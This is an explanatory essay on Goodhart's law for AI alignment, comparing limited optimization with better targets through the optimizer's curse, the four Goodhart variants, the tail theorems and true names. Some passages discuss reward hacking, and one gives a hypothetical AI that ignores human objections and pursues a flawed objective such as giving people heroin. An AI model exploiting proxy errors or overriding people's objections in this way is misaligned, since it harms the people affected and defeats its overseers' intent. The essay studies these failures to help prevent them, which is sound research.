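# Limiting Optimization or Perfecting the Target: Two Responses to Goodhart's Law

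## What is Goodhart's law, and what are the two responses to it?

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...", wording he repeated in Goodhart (2006). For example, when a central bank tries to control the quantity of one kind of money, banks can invent new financial assets that fall outside the definition, and the quantity is no longer as reliable a guide for the central bank.

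Most people know a shorter version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) credits it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was following an essay by Keith Hoskin and writing about audits of British universities. Her version is stronger because it allows no exceptions, whereas Goodhart wrote only that regularities "tend to" collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to AI catastrophe, makes the milder argument that a measure's correlation with a goal does not show that maximizing the measure maximizes the goal, but that it does not follow that every measure becomes harmful.

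The standard illustration is a Soviet nail factory. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend), retells the story in *Why Agent Foundations?*. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, and within a few years it was making huge numbers of nails too small to be much use. The planners then rewarded total weight, and the factory switched to heavy lumps of steel. The story is probably part legend (a Soviet satirical magazine ran a cartoon of it in the 1950s), but in it, the number of nails was a sensible measure of the factory's work until the factory's rewards depended on it.

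### Measuring how hard something is optimized

V denotes the *true value*, which is what the designers care about, whether or not anyone can write it down. U denotes the *proxy*, the score used in its place. For the factory, V is the use that builders get from the nails, and U was first the number of nails and then their weight.

Saying that someone optimizes U "hard" requires a comparison with a *base distribution*. This is a reference set of ordinary actions with their probabilities, such as the nails the factory would make if nobody paid a bonus, or what a human would do in an AI system's place. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed counting optimization pressure in bits against such a baseline. The number of bits is log₂(1/q), where q is the fraction of the base distribution that scores at least as well as the chosen option. An option at the edge of the top half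 counts as one bit, the top 1 percent as 6.6 bits, and the top 0.1 percent as 10. Each further bit halves q, so 20 bits corresponds to an outcome that ordinary behaviour would produce about once in a million tries.

The number of bits depends heavily on the baseline. A slightly above-average play scores about one bit against the work of professional playwrights, but vastly more against random shuffles of the letters in a book, because almost none of those shuffles produce a readable play. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* compares several other ways to calculate the figure.

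Often an optimizer shifts its probabilities around gradually, with no sharp line below which it discards everything. *KL divergence* covers that case. Write B for the base distribution and P for the distribution of what the optimizer actually does. Then

KL(P‖B) = Σ P(x) · log₂( P(x) / B(x) )

where the sum runs over all options x. The logarithm records how many times likelier the optimizer has made an option, and the sum averages this over the options it picks. A coin that used to be fair and now lands heads nine times in ten has moved 0.53 bits from its old self. If an optimizer throws away everything outside the top 1 percent and otherwise leaves the odds alone, each surviving option becomes 100 times likelier, and the KL divergence comes to 6.6 bits, the same as the simple count. But KL divergence ignores direction. An agent that picked only from the *worst* 1 percent would sit 6.6 bits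 from the baseline too.

### The optimizer's curse

Noise alone can make high scores misleading, even when nobody is gaming the measure. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. In their simplest case, which the Effective Altruism Forum's page on the *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, a person chooses among three options that are all worth zero. The person's estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect it to fall short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

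That disappointment does no harm, because the options are equally good. It becomes harmful when some estimates are noisier than others. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital about a concept that Yudkowsky named, gives an example. Five actions are really worth $10 each, and their estimates have a spread of $2. Another five are really worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a spread of $100.

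The highest estimate among the five good actions will be about $12. Each of the five bad actions has a 37 percent chance of beating that by luck, so the chance that all five fall short is 0.63 to the fifth power, a bit under 10 percent. Someone who takes the action with the highest estimate therefore ends up with a bad one about nine times in ten, typically expecting something like $100 and losing $20.

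A wider search makes this worse. The highest estimate among five bad actions averages about $96. Among fifty it averages $205, and among five hundred, $284. Over the same range, the highest estimate among the good actions rises only from $12 to $16, so with fifty of each kind, a good action has practically no chance of being chosen. The bad actions are still worth −$20, but a wider search is more likely to turn up a large error, and the large errors are all in the estimates of bad actions.

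The remedy is to trust noisy estimates less, which requires knowing which ones are noisy. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) studies a version of the problem in which boxes hold hidden rewards. Earlier work on that version had suggested subtracting a multiple of each estimate's spread from the estimate. In the example above, subtracting two spreads cuts the chance of a bad pick from 90 percent to about 5 percent. Smith and Winkler's remedy was Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a belief about what such actions are usually worth, and moves each estimate towards it, noisier estimates more than precise ones. If such actions are usually worth within about $20 of zero, an estimate of $96 with a spread of $100 shrinks to under $4, while an estimate of $12 with a spread of $2 hardly changes.

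This works only if the prior and the spreads are about right. Someone who thought the bad estimates had a spread of $10 would shrink the $96 only to $77 and choose badly again. Arbital's article makes the general point that a wide enough search will find the options for which the prior or the spreads are most wrong.

*Goodhart's curse* is Yudkowsky's name for the same effect when U is a goal that people have given to a powerful AI. An agent that searches for the highest U will tend to choose options where U overstates V, even if U is an unbiased estimate of V on any one option and the agent has no ill will. More evidence does not fix an error in the definition of the goal. Arbital's example is an AI whose designers define human values in terms of some fact about human brains. At first, the AI's uncertainty about what the definition implies is a safeguard, because it leads the AI to treat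 people's objections as information. Later it studies brains closely enough to be certain. If the definition ranks "give people heroin" highest, people's objections no longer give the AI new information, and it goes ahead.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways U and V can diverge, and noise is only one of them. The two obvious fixes, improving the target and optimizing it less strongly, do not work equally well against all four.

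*Regressional* Goodhart is the optimizer's curse again. U equals V plus noise, so selecting for a high U also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this happens with every inexact measure. A more accurate proxy shrinks the effect. Optimizing less hard usually does not help, because when U is equally noisy for every option, the option with the highest U is still the best bet, though not as good as it looks. The ten actions are an exception because some of their scores are much noisier than others.

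*Extremal* Goodhart happens when strong selection leads to conditions where the old relationship between U and V no longer holds. A wind gauge that is accurate in ordinary weather may read low in a gale beyond its design limits, so anyone relying on it would underestimate the damage. The natural fix is to optimize less, which keeps the optimizer in familiar conditions. A better target would also work, but it would have to be accurate in conditions nobody has observed yet.

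In the *causal* variant, someone changes U in a way that does not affect V. For example, a teacher who alters students' grades raises them without teaching the students anything. Fixing this requires a better target, or at least a better understanding of what causes what. Optimizing less can limit the harm, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that moderate interventions sometimes work better than extreme ones, but altering the grades only slightly still does not teach the students anything.

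*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The remedy for outside adversaries like these is a target that is harder to fake. Limiting optimization helps more when the adversaries come from the search itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, points out that a large enough space of strategies is bound to contain some adversarial ones, which appear only once the optimization is powerful enough to reach them.

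The survey also puts the four variants in a rough order of appearance as optimization grows stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. If that is right, a proxy that holds up under weak optimization may still fail in the later ways under stronger optimization. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional variant hardly seems to be what the original law was about, and that "adversarial" covers too much. The first objection looks fair as history, but regressional failure needs a different fix from the others, which is a reason to keep it separate.

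### Two quantities that one can change

To compare the two repairs, the table gives the average true worth of the action chosen under each of four rules, first with Yudkowsky's ten actions and then with fifty actions of each kind. The last rule uses the Bayesian correction with the right spreads.

| Rule | 10 actions | 100 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Pick any action at random | −$5 | −$5 |
| Pick at random from the half with the highest estimates | −$1.50 | −$1.50 |
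| Take the highest estimate | −$17 | −$20 |
| Correct the estimates, then take the highest | about $10 | about $10 |

Picking from the better-looking half of the list, which is one bit of optimization pressure, beats both picking blindly and taking the top estimate. It does not get worse as the list grows and does not require knowing which estimates are bad, but it still loses money on average. Correcting the estimates does far better, though it requires knowing the spreads.

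More generally, the damage depends on how far U departs from V among the options the optimizer can reach, and on how far into the extremes of U the optimizer goes. Perfecting the target tries to narrow the gap between U and V. The most ambitious version is Wentworth's search for "true names", mathematical formulations of a concept that keep working however hard anyone optimizes them. Limiting optimization, also called *mild* or *soft optimization*, means pursuing a goal without searching for its extreme. Examples are the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of a base distribution, much as in the table's second row, and the satisficer, which accepts any option above a set threshold. Each quantity matters less when the other is small. A flaw in U does no damage if it affects only options the optimizer never reaches, and going to the extremes of U does no damage if U matches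 V exactly.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) combines the quality of the target and the optimization pressure in one model. It measures quality by how many bits of information U carries about V, and it sets the pressure with a parameter, λ. The agent maximizes λ times its expected U, minus the KL divergence from a baseline of policies that anyone could choose without knowing V or the environment. The agent stays close to the baseline when λ is near zero and can move further from it as λ grows.

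They prove a lower bound on the information that a target must carry if an unrestrained agent is to pursue it safely. The bound is very large when most outcomes are nearly worthless and any particular outcome is hard to bring about. For a coding agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest it is in the millions or billions of terabytes. They also prove a more hopeful result called Goldilocks' Law, which states that for any positive budget of bits, some proxy and some setting of λ let the agent beat the baseline.

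Neither theorem settles much in practice. The bound assumes that learning the value of one outcome teaches nothing about the others or, in an extended version, that what is learned applies perfectly within known groups of outcomes and not at all between groups. Real values are probably more regular than that, and a learned target could exploit the regularity. Goldilocks' Law does not determine the good setting of λ or how much it gains.

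Researchers disagree about whether either repair is feasible. Wentworth thinks that exact formulations are rare but that people do find them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers cannot in practice translate what they want into a formal objective, and that training would miss the objective even if they could, so the only safe course is to limit optimization. But the paper also argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which more optimization becomes harmful, which makes it hard to decide where to set the limit. The limit must also be specified, and Arbital's article warns that strong optimization may return through any loophole in the definition of mild optimization.

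Can anyone write a target exact enough to need no limit? Can anyone set a limit that is tight enough to be safe but still leaves the system useful, without already knowing where the target fails? If both are only partly possible, it matters a great deal whether they can be combined, so that a somewhat better target allows a somewhat looser limit.

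## When does optimizing a proxy harder do harm?

Optimizing an imperfect proxy U harder often helps, and in some models it keeps helping without limit. Theorists have studied two main ways it can become harmful. Resources can run short, so that the optimizer can raise U only by taking resources from things that U leaves out. Or U can contain rare but enormous errors, so that a strong enough search finds little besides those errors.

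### Leaving something out of the proxy

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world as a list of features that people care about. Each feature is a number with a minimum value, and V rises whenever any feature rises. U counts only some of the features. Raising any feature uses up more of a budget that all the features share. The optimizer can move the world along any path within the budget, as long as U ends up as high as possible.

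Their example is a content recommendation system with four features, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. V is the sum of the four. The squares of the four features can add up to at most 100, representing users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and engagement quality is harder but measurable, so the designers build the proxy U from those two. As the optimizer works, V rises, levels off and then falls, and the same happens whichever two features the designers pick. If no feature can drop below zero, V is highest at 20, with 5 of each feature. An optimizer that maximizes revenue plus engagement quality ends with 7.07 of each and none of the other two, which lowers V to about 14.1.

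Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this pattern is general. If the optimizer settles on a final state, every feature that U leaves out is at its floor in that state. Suppose instead that the optimizer has settled on a state where community well-being is above its floor. Lowering well-being slightly would free some of the budget without changing U, which ignores well-being. Because costs change continuously, the freed budget would allow some small increase in revenue, which would raise U. The optimizer would therefore have a better state available and would not have settled on this one.

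The argument does not depend on the optimizer's algorithm or on how many features U counts. If U covers nine features out of ten, the tenth still falls to its minimum. The argument does assume that lowering an uncounted feature frees resources, which can be false. If users leave when the community sours, for example, cutting well-being reduces revenue, so the optimizer has a reason to keep some of it. The model does allow all the features to rise together while there is room in the budget, so one reader went too far in the discussion under Thomas and Kwa's post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) by objecting that the model, unlike the real world, makes it impossible for everything to improve at once.

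A feature at its floor is also not always a disaster, because the features that U counts might make up for the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition called *compactness*. For any level of V, the states that reach that level within the budget, ignoring the floors, must form a bounded region. Moving far enough in any direction then either breaks the budget or takes V below that level. Roughly speaking, diminishing returns are enough for this, if the value added by each extra unit of resources spent on a feature shrinks towards zero. Under compactness, maximizing any incomplete proxy eventually takes V below any given level, provided that the floor of some uncounted feature is low enough.

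### Neth's two conditions

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the result about floors but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for harm. Neth's main example has two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). The true value V is x + y, but beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy U is just x. Neither feature can go below zero, and the budget requires 2^x + 2^y to be at most 20. V is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32.

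If the world starts at (3, 3) and the optimizer uses up the spare budget before it cuts into beauty, V changes as follows.

| Happiness (x, the proxy) | Beauty (y) | V |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Giving up the third unit of beauty adds 0.42 of happiness, giving up the second adds 0.17, and giving up the last adds 0.08. The proxy improves at every step, but V ends well below where it started. The model doesn't require the optimizer to use the spare budget first, so V could also fall from the start.

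If the world starts at (2, 2), V is 4. The optimizer can raise happiness to 4 without changing beauty, which raises V to 6. It then follows the same path, which lowers V to 4.25. It loses most of the gain, but the world is still slightly better off than at the start.

Compactness holds from both starting points, so it is too weak to distinguish the harmful case from the harmless one. The floor at zero limits the damage, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem guarantees harm only if the floor is low enough. If beauty could fall to −10, V would end at about −5.7.

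Neth argues that compactness is also too strong, because it rules out any V that has a lower bound. An S-shaped function of x + y that runs between 0 and 1 ranks every state exactly as V does, so the optimizer does the same harm from (3, 3). But every state scores above −1 on this function, so the states above that level form an unbounded region and compactness fails.

Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds when every feasible state with the highest V has at least one uncounted feature above its floor. Maximizing U sends all the uncounted features to their floors, so it then cannot reach a state with the highest V. *Actual Balance*, which is more demanding, holds when some uncounted feature is above its floor today and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. Maximizing U must then eventually leave the world worse off than it is now. In the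 example, Minimal Balance holds from any starting state. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), where V is 6 and no state without beauty has a V above 4.25, but not from (2, 2), where V is 4.

These conditions also require less precision about V. Compactness requires a numerical scale of value, whereas Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states and Minimal Balance only a fact about which states are best. But Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. The theorem establishes that an uncounted feature ends at its floor, and Actual Balance adds that this would be worse than today. Still, it makes a vague worry specific enough to discuss one feature at a time. For example, if a university department would not accept papers of no significance, however many it could publish, then Actual Balance holds for a department that maximizes its publication count.

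Neth measures the damage against both the best state and the current one. In the example, the loss compared with the best state is 2.4, so it would be worth giving up as much as 2.4 to measure beauty properly. Compared with the current state, there is a loss of 1.75 when starting from (3, 3) and a small gain of 0.25 when starting from (2, 2).

All of these results concern where the optimizer ends up, so they do not show when V starts to fall without further assumptions about the optimizer's path. The work on errors comes closer to showing this because it tracks V as selection grows harder.

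### When harder selection keeps helping

Optimization can be modeled as keeping only the top fraction q of options ranked by a proxy U, which equals the true value V plus an error. Scott Garrabrant, who helped devise the four-way classification of Goodhart failures, pointed out that a smaller q always helps when U and V are positively correlated and jointly normal. In that case, according to Arbital, taking the option with the highest U is the best strategy for getting a high V. For example, if V has a standard deviation of 1 and the error is independent of V with a standard deviation of 0.5, every extra point of U brings 0.8 points of V on average, however high U already is.

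*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that even here the correlation between U and V *within* the top fraction goes to zero, though extremely slowly. The top options all have nearly the same U, so most of the differences in V among them have nothing to do with U. A fading correlation is therefore not a sign of harm by itself. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the result to errors that depend on V. In its bell-curve setting, V keeps rising as long as it varies more than the error does.

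Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy* also shows how easily the good case can fail. Suppose the bell curve is the same, with a correlation of 0.8, but only points within a distance of 5 from the centre can exist. V then rises with U until U reaches about 3.9 and V about 3.1. Beyond that, the limit forces V down, to at most 2.2 when U is 4.5 and to zero when U reaches its maximum of 5. This resembles Neth's budget, where getting the last bit of the proxy means giving up everything else. But fewer than one option in 20,000 has a U above 3.9, so a search through a thousand options would probably stay in the range where V rises with U.

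### Why the tails matter

Even without a boundary, the outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Thomas and Kwa explain this by finding the most likely way to reach a high score. Suppose that U has to reach 10, and that V and the error each follow a bell curve with a spread of 1. The relative likelihood of getting all 10 points from one of them is e^−50, against e^−25 for getting 5 from each. High scores therefore come from a mixture of the two, so V rises too. Now suppose that likelihoods fall off much more slowly, as e^−√x. Getting all 10 points from one source has a relative likelihood of e^−3.2, against e^−4.5 for getting 5 from each. High scores are then almost all V or almost all error, and whichever has the heavier tail supplies nearly all of them.

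Whether optimizing a proxy harder does harm depends partly on whether the tail of the proxy's error is lighter or heavier than an exponential curve, e^−x. Thomas and Kwa prove that if the error is independent of V and its tail is lighter than an exponential, harder selection raises V without limit. If the error's tail is heavier than an exponential and sufficiently heavier than V's, the average V of the selected options eventually returns to the average of all options. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty does not prevent this failure in language-model training.

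One reader objected to calling an outcome "catastrophic" when it only returns to the starting point, and worried that an AI company might take the theorem as proof that optimization does no harm. Thomas and Kwa replied that how harmful the outcome is depends on the starting point. If the base distribution is the behaviour of an untuned model, returning to it means alignment training has achieved nothing. For a very capable system, random behaviour might be a disaster.

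Majka and El-Mhamdi sort the possible outcomes into four regimes.

| Regime | V as selection on U gets harder | A setting that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Rises to its maximum, and U stays informative among the top options | V has a heavy tail and the error a light one |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum, although U stops being informative among the top options | V and the error both follow bell curves |
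| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | V has a light tail, and the error an independent heavy one |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | V has a light tail, and the error a heavy one that is largest where V is low |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" more loosely, for any case where U and V become negatively correlated among the top options. In one example, V is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error follows a heavy-tailed power law. As selection gets stricter, average V climbs close to 1 and then drops back to 0.5. Under Majka and El-Mhamdi's definition, this case is only weak, because V returns to its overall average rather than falling to zero.

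The negative correlation arises because, when a power-law error exceeds a high threshold, the expected excess is proportional to the threshold. An option with a low V needs a larger error to get into the top fraction, so its error tends to exceed the required amount by more, and it tends to end up with a higher score than the good options. With an exponential error, the expected excess is the same for every threshold, and V only levels off, at about 0.9 if the error averages 0.1.

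When V and the error both follow power laws, the one with the heavier tail eventually dominates, but this may take a lot of selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the harm appears only after about 22 bits of selection, or one option in four million. The proxy would still have looked excellent in tests at 15 or 20 bits.

### Errors that depend on the true value

In all of these models except the one labelled strong in the table and Majka and El-Mhamdi's bell curves, the error is independent of V. Critics in the discussion of Thomas and Kwa's post find that implausible, because the usual worry about a proxy is extremal failure. For example, an expert judge may rate ordinary research proposals accurately, but the judge's rating of a proposal that contains superhumanly clever manipulation no longer relates to quality in the usual way. Thomas and Kwa agree that independence is a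 strong assumption. They chose it to isolate regressional failure, and under it V cannot fall below the average of all options.

Optimizing a proxy U harder can reduce the true goal V when the proxy's error is not independent of V. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same spread at every level of V, but has the thickest tail where V is worst. Selecting harder on U then drives average V down without limit. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong case, large errors are more likely where V is low, and average V falls to its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Doubling the cutoff on U eventually divides average V by 4 for one setting of the tail, and by 16 for a lighter one.

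Optimizing a proxy harder can fail even when its errors are light-tailed. A counterexample under Thomas and Kwa's post gives V a bell curve with a spread of 1 and adds a bell-curve error with a spread of 2, but only to options whose V lies between −1 and 1. The other options have no error. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre options with large positive errors, so average V never rises much above 1, however high U is. If the same error applied to every option, average V would rise by 0.2 for each point of U, without limit. Removing the error from the best options therefore makes the proxy worse at finding them.

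### One fault in a thousand

A good proxy can fail suddenly, as in this simple example. The true value, V, follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy, U, equals V for 999 options in 1,000. The remaining option has a fault that adds 100 to U and nothing to V.

Among the top 1 percent of options by score, one in ten is faulty. The other nine are really among the best, with an average V of 2.70, so the whole group averages about 2.43. The top 0.1 percent are all faulty, and their average V is about 0, the same as for options picked at random. The table shows average V at these levels for this proxy, for one whose error has the same overall size but follows an ordinary bell curve, and for a perfect proxy.

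| Options kept | Bits | Average V, one fault in 1,000 | Average V, bell-curve error | Average V, perfect proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 3.3 | 1.74 | 0.53 | 1.75 |
| Top 1% | 6.6 | 2.43 | 0.80 | 2.67 |
| Top 0.2% | 9.0 | 1.68 | 0.96 | 3.17 |
| Top 0.1% | 10.0 | 0 | 1.02 | 3.37 |
| Top 0.01% | 13.3 | 1.75 | 1.19 | 3.96 |

Both flawed proxies have a correlation of 0.30 with V. The faulty one is three times better than the other at 6.6 bits but worthless at 10 bits, so correlation alone does not determine how much optimization is safe.

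V recovers in the last row because every fault adds exactly 100, so once only faulty options remain, U ranks them correctly by V. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar rise, fall and second rise in numerical calculations with a different error, though they could not prove it. The recovery in this example is fragile, since V in the last row would be about 0.09 if the faults varied in size, with a spread of 20 around 100. The example also shows a weakness of the regimes as a guide to practice. An error that never exceeds 100 counts as light-tailed, so in the limit V rises for ever, but that doesn't help someone who stops at 10 bits.

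### What this means for the two responses

For those who want a better target, average accuracy is the wrong thing to improve. Cutting every fault from 100 to 50 raises the correlation from 0.30 to 0.53 but leaves the table's column for the faulty proxy unchanged. Making the faults a hundred times rarer moves the collapse from 10 bits to about 16.6. Thomas and Kwa frame a large part of alignment as finding an evaluator whose errors are light-tailed, even on plans far more complicated than those people normally judge. The prospects are worse in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where adding features to U still leaves every missing one at its floor.

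Limiting optimization requires less knowledge than perfecting the target. Someone who knows only that faults affect at most one option in 1,000 can keep the top 1 percent and be sure that no more than a tenth of the picks are faulty. This yields 2.43, compared with the 3.37 that a perfect proxy would deliver at 10 bits. A different limit works in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where gains in a suitable U are gains in V if the optimizer holds every uncounted feature constant. But they admit that it is hard to do this for a large set of unlisted features, and they also consider changing the proxy over time.

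Both responses would be easier if people could tell in advance whether optimizing a proxy harder would do harm. For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb that the fraction kept should be at least √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between U and V. A correlation of 0.9 permits selecting down to about the top half, and 0.99 down to the top 14 percent. Selecting the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is cautious. It would forbid any selection with the one-in-1,000 proxy, which works well for selecting the top 1 percent, and it would have stopped optimization at 8 bits in the example that failed at 22.

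Testing does not settle the matter either, because a random sample of 500 options has a 61 percent chance of containing no fault, in which case the proxy looks perfect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose designers underestimate how strongly past content shapes a user's tastes. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual benefit. The best algorithm scored 56,539 on actual benefit, while the one the measure ranked highest scored 986. They present this as a toy model, but it shows how extreme errors could plausibly arise when an algorithm changes its users, since a test on fixed data cannot detect that change.

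They also make a more speculative suggestion. If U never takes extreme values, then an enormous positive error can occur only where V is enormously negative. The question would then be whether the options within reach include disasters more extreme than the successes. People may be able to judge this without writing V down.

Maier and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that the tail of the error is unknowable if nobody can write V down. They also argue that errors can grow along any dimension the proxy leaves unconstrained, so they treat the strong regime as a plausible default for general-purpose AI. The first claim is hard to dispute for a goal as broad as satisfying human preferences. The second goes further than the tail theorems, which cover only particular distributions, and rests more on the kind of argument Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make about missing features. For narrower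 tasks, people can sometimes estimate how often a proxy goes badly wrong, but the estimate has to cover options as rare as those being selected. Checking directly that a proxy is safe at 20 bits of selection means judging the true value of millions of options, which the proxy was meant to avoid.

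## What would make a target survive any amount of optimization?

Testing covers only the options someone tries, but a proof can cover all of them. Wentworth's idea of a true name, a formulation that survives any amount of optimization, depends on this difference.

In the main example in Wentworth's 2022 post *Why Agent Foundations?*, engineers are designing secure equipment whose circuits give off a faint radio signal, which an eavesdropper might use to learn what is passing through them. The engineers need a precise requirement that means "no leak". Requiring zero *correlation* between the radio signal and the internal signals isn't enough, because a clever eavesdropper can still get at the secrets with more elaborate statistics. If they instead require zero *mutual information*, even the cleverest eavesdropper learns nothing from the radio signal.

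### Zero correlation and zero mutual information

Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. For an internal signal X and a radio signal Y, it is

ρ = ( E[XY] − E[X]·E[Y] ) / ( σ(X)·σ(Y) )

where E stands for an average and σ for a standard deviation.

Suppose a wire carries −3, −1, 1 or 3 volts with equal probability, and the radio signal copies the voltage but flips its sign half the time at random. When the wire is at 3 volts, the radio reads 3 or −3. The product XY is then positive as often as it is negative, so all the averages in the formula are zero and so is the correlation. But an eavesdropper who reads 3 on the radio knows that the wire is at 3 or −3.

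Comparing the squares of the two signals reveals the flaw, because the squares always match. This comparison is a fourth-order statistic, since it averages a product of four factors (X·X·Y·Y), and Wentworth's eavesdropper also uses fourth-order statistics. The engineers could add a rule that the squares must be uncorrelated too, but then they would need rules for sines, exponentials and every other function, and the list would never be complete.

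Mutual information starts from *entropy*, the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out something's state. *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* gives the example of a system with eight equally likely states, which takes three questions, or 3 bits. The wire has four states, so its entropy is 2 bits. Once the eavesdropper has heard the radio, one question remains (is the voltage positive?). Mutual information is the number of bits saved, here 2 − 1 = 1. An equivalent formula is

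I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log₂( p(x,y) / ( p(x)·p(y) ) )

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. In the example, eight pairs can occur, each with probability 1/8. If the signals were unrelated, all sixteen pairs would occur, each with probability 1/16. The ratio is 2 for every pair that occurs, and its logarithm is 1. The formula is a KL divergence, with unrelated signals as the baseline.

Mutual information is zero only when p(x,y) equals p(x)·p(y) for every pair. A radio reading then does not change the odds on the wire's voltage, so the eavesdropper's best guess is the same after listening as before. More computing power does not help, because no calculation on Y can give more information about X than Y itself contains. The condition is also equivalent to every bounded function of X being uncorrelated with every bounded function of Y, so this one equation covers every rule on the engineers'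 endless list.

### Being nearly right everywhere

One reader of the post replied that real systems never reach exactly zero. Wentworth's answer was an argument about proxies in general. Suppose that U is within e of V for every option. Let a be the option with the highest V, and b the option with the highest U, which the optimizer picks. Then:

- V(b) ≥ U(b) − e, because U overstates V by at most e.
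- U(b) ≥ U(a), because b has the highest U.
- U(a) ≥ V(a) − e, because U understates V by at most e.

Suppose the target U is within e of the true value V for every option. If a is the option with the highest true value and b is the option that U scores highest, then V(b) ≥ V(a) − 2e, so maximizing U loses at most 2e of true value. For example, let e be 1, and let two options be worth 10 and 8.01. If U scores the better one at 9 and the worse one at 9.01, the optimizer picks the worse one and loses 1.99.

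The proof does not depend on the number of options or the strength of the search, so the guarantee is the same at 20 bits of optimization pressure as at 200. Wentworth concludes that "Goodhart problems are about generalization, not approximation". A proxy is fine if its errors are small everywhere. Problems arise when a proxy is accurate in familiar conditions but not even roughly right in others, as with the wind gauge in a gale.

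Requiring the error to stay within e everywhere is a severe condition, because e is the largest error rather than the typical one. The earlier proxy with one fault in a thousand has an average error of only 0.1, but its largest error is 100. The bound then only limits the loss to 200, which is useless when V rarely goes above 4. If the errors follow a bell curve, no finite e covers all possible options. Among a million options, the largest error will be about five times the standard deviation, and it grows as the search covers more options.

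Small errors can also add up. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a paper on reward hacking (raising a proxy score in ways that lower the true one), mentions earlier work that assumes the proxy is within a constant of the true reward for every state and action. But a policy, a complete rule for how an agent behaves, collects reward over many steps. If the error is at most 0.01 per step, it can reach 10 over 1,000 steps, and the bound on the loss becomes 20.

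The size of e also means little until one compares it with what is at stake. Suppose a good action has a V of 0.01 and a bad one −0.01, and U swaps the two values. The scores are nearly identical, but maximizing U picks the bad action. If U is instead 1,000 times V, the scores are far apart, but U still ranks the actions correctly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes the usual way of measuring distance between reward functions, which adds up squared differences, for the same reason.

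*STARC* (2023) proposes a better family of distances, which ignore differences that do not affect how the reward functions rank policies. A small STARC distance between two reward functions is both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, where regret is the true value lost by optimizing the wrong function. The paper also proves that any other distance with both properties agrees with these up to constant factors, so there is essentially one right way to measure how close a target is. But calculating the distance from U to V requires knowing V.

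The uniform bound tolerates some error, but a stricter standard tolerates none. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. It proves that, over the set of all policies, only trivial proxies qualify, and that considering only policies that score well on the proxy does not help. Roughly, this is because agents can mix policies at random, so expected reward behaves like a slope over the space of policies. If the slopes of the proxy and the true reward point in even slightly different directions, some small step raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* considers this definition "clearly too restrictive", which seems right for most purposes, because a proxy that ranks two nearly equal policies in the wrong order counts as hackable even though the mistake loses almost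 no true reward.

Kwa pointed out to Wentworth that a target can be safe without being close to V everywhere, since V also keeps rising when the errors are independent and light-tailed, as in Thomas and Kwa's theorem. Where independence is implausible, it is safer to rely on the uniform bound.

### Can anyone check that a leak is zero?

Readers also criticized the mutual information example. The reader who said that real systems never reach zero added that nobody could confirm a zero, since this would take infinitely many samples. If two independent fair coins are each flipped three times and both land heads, heads, tails, the mutual information in the sample is 0.92 bits, although the true value is zero.

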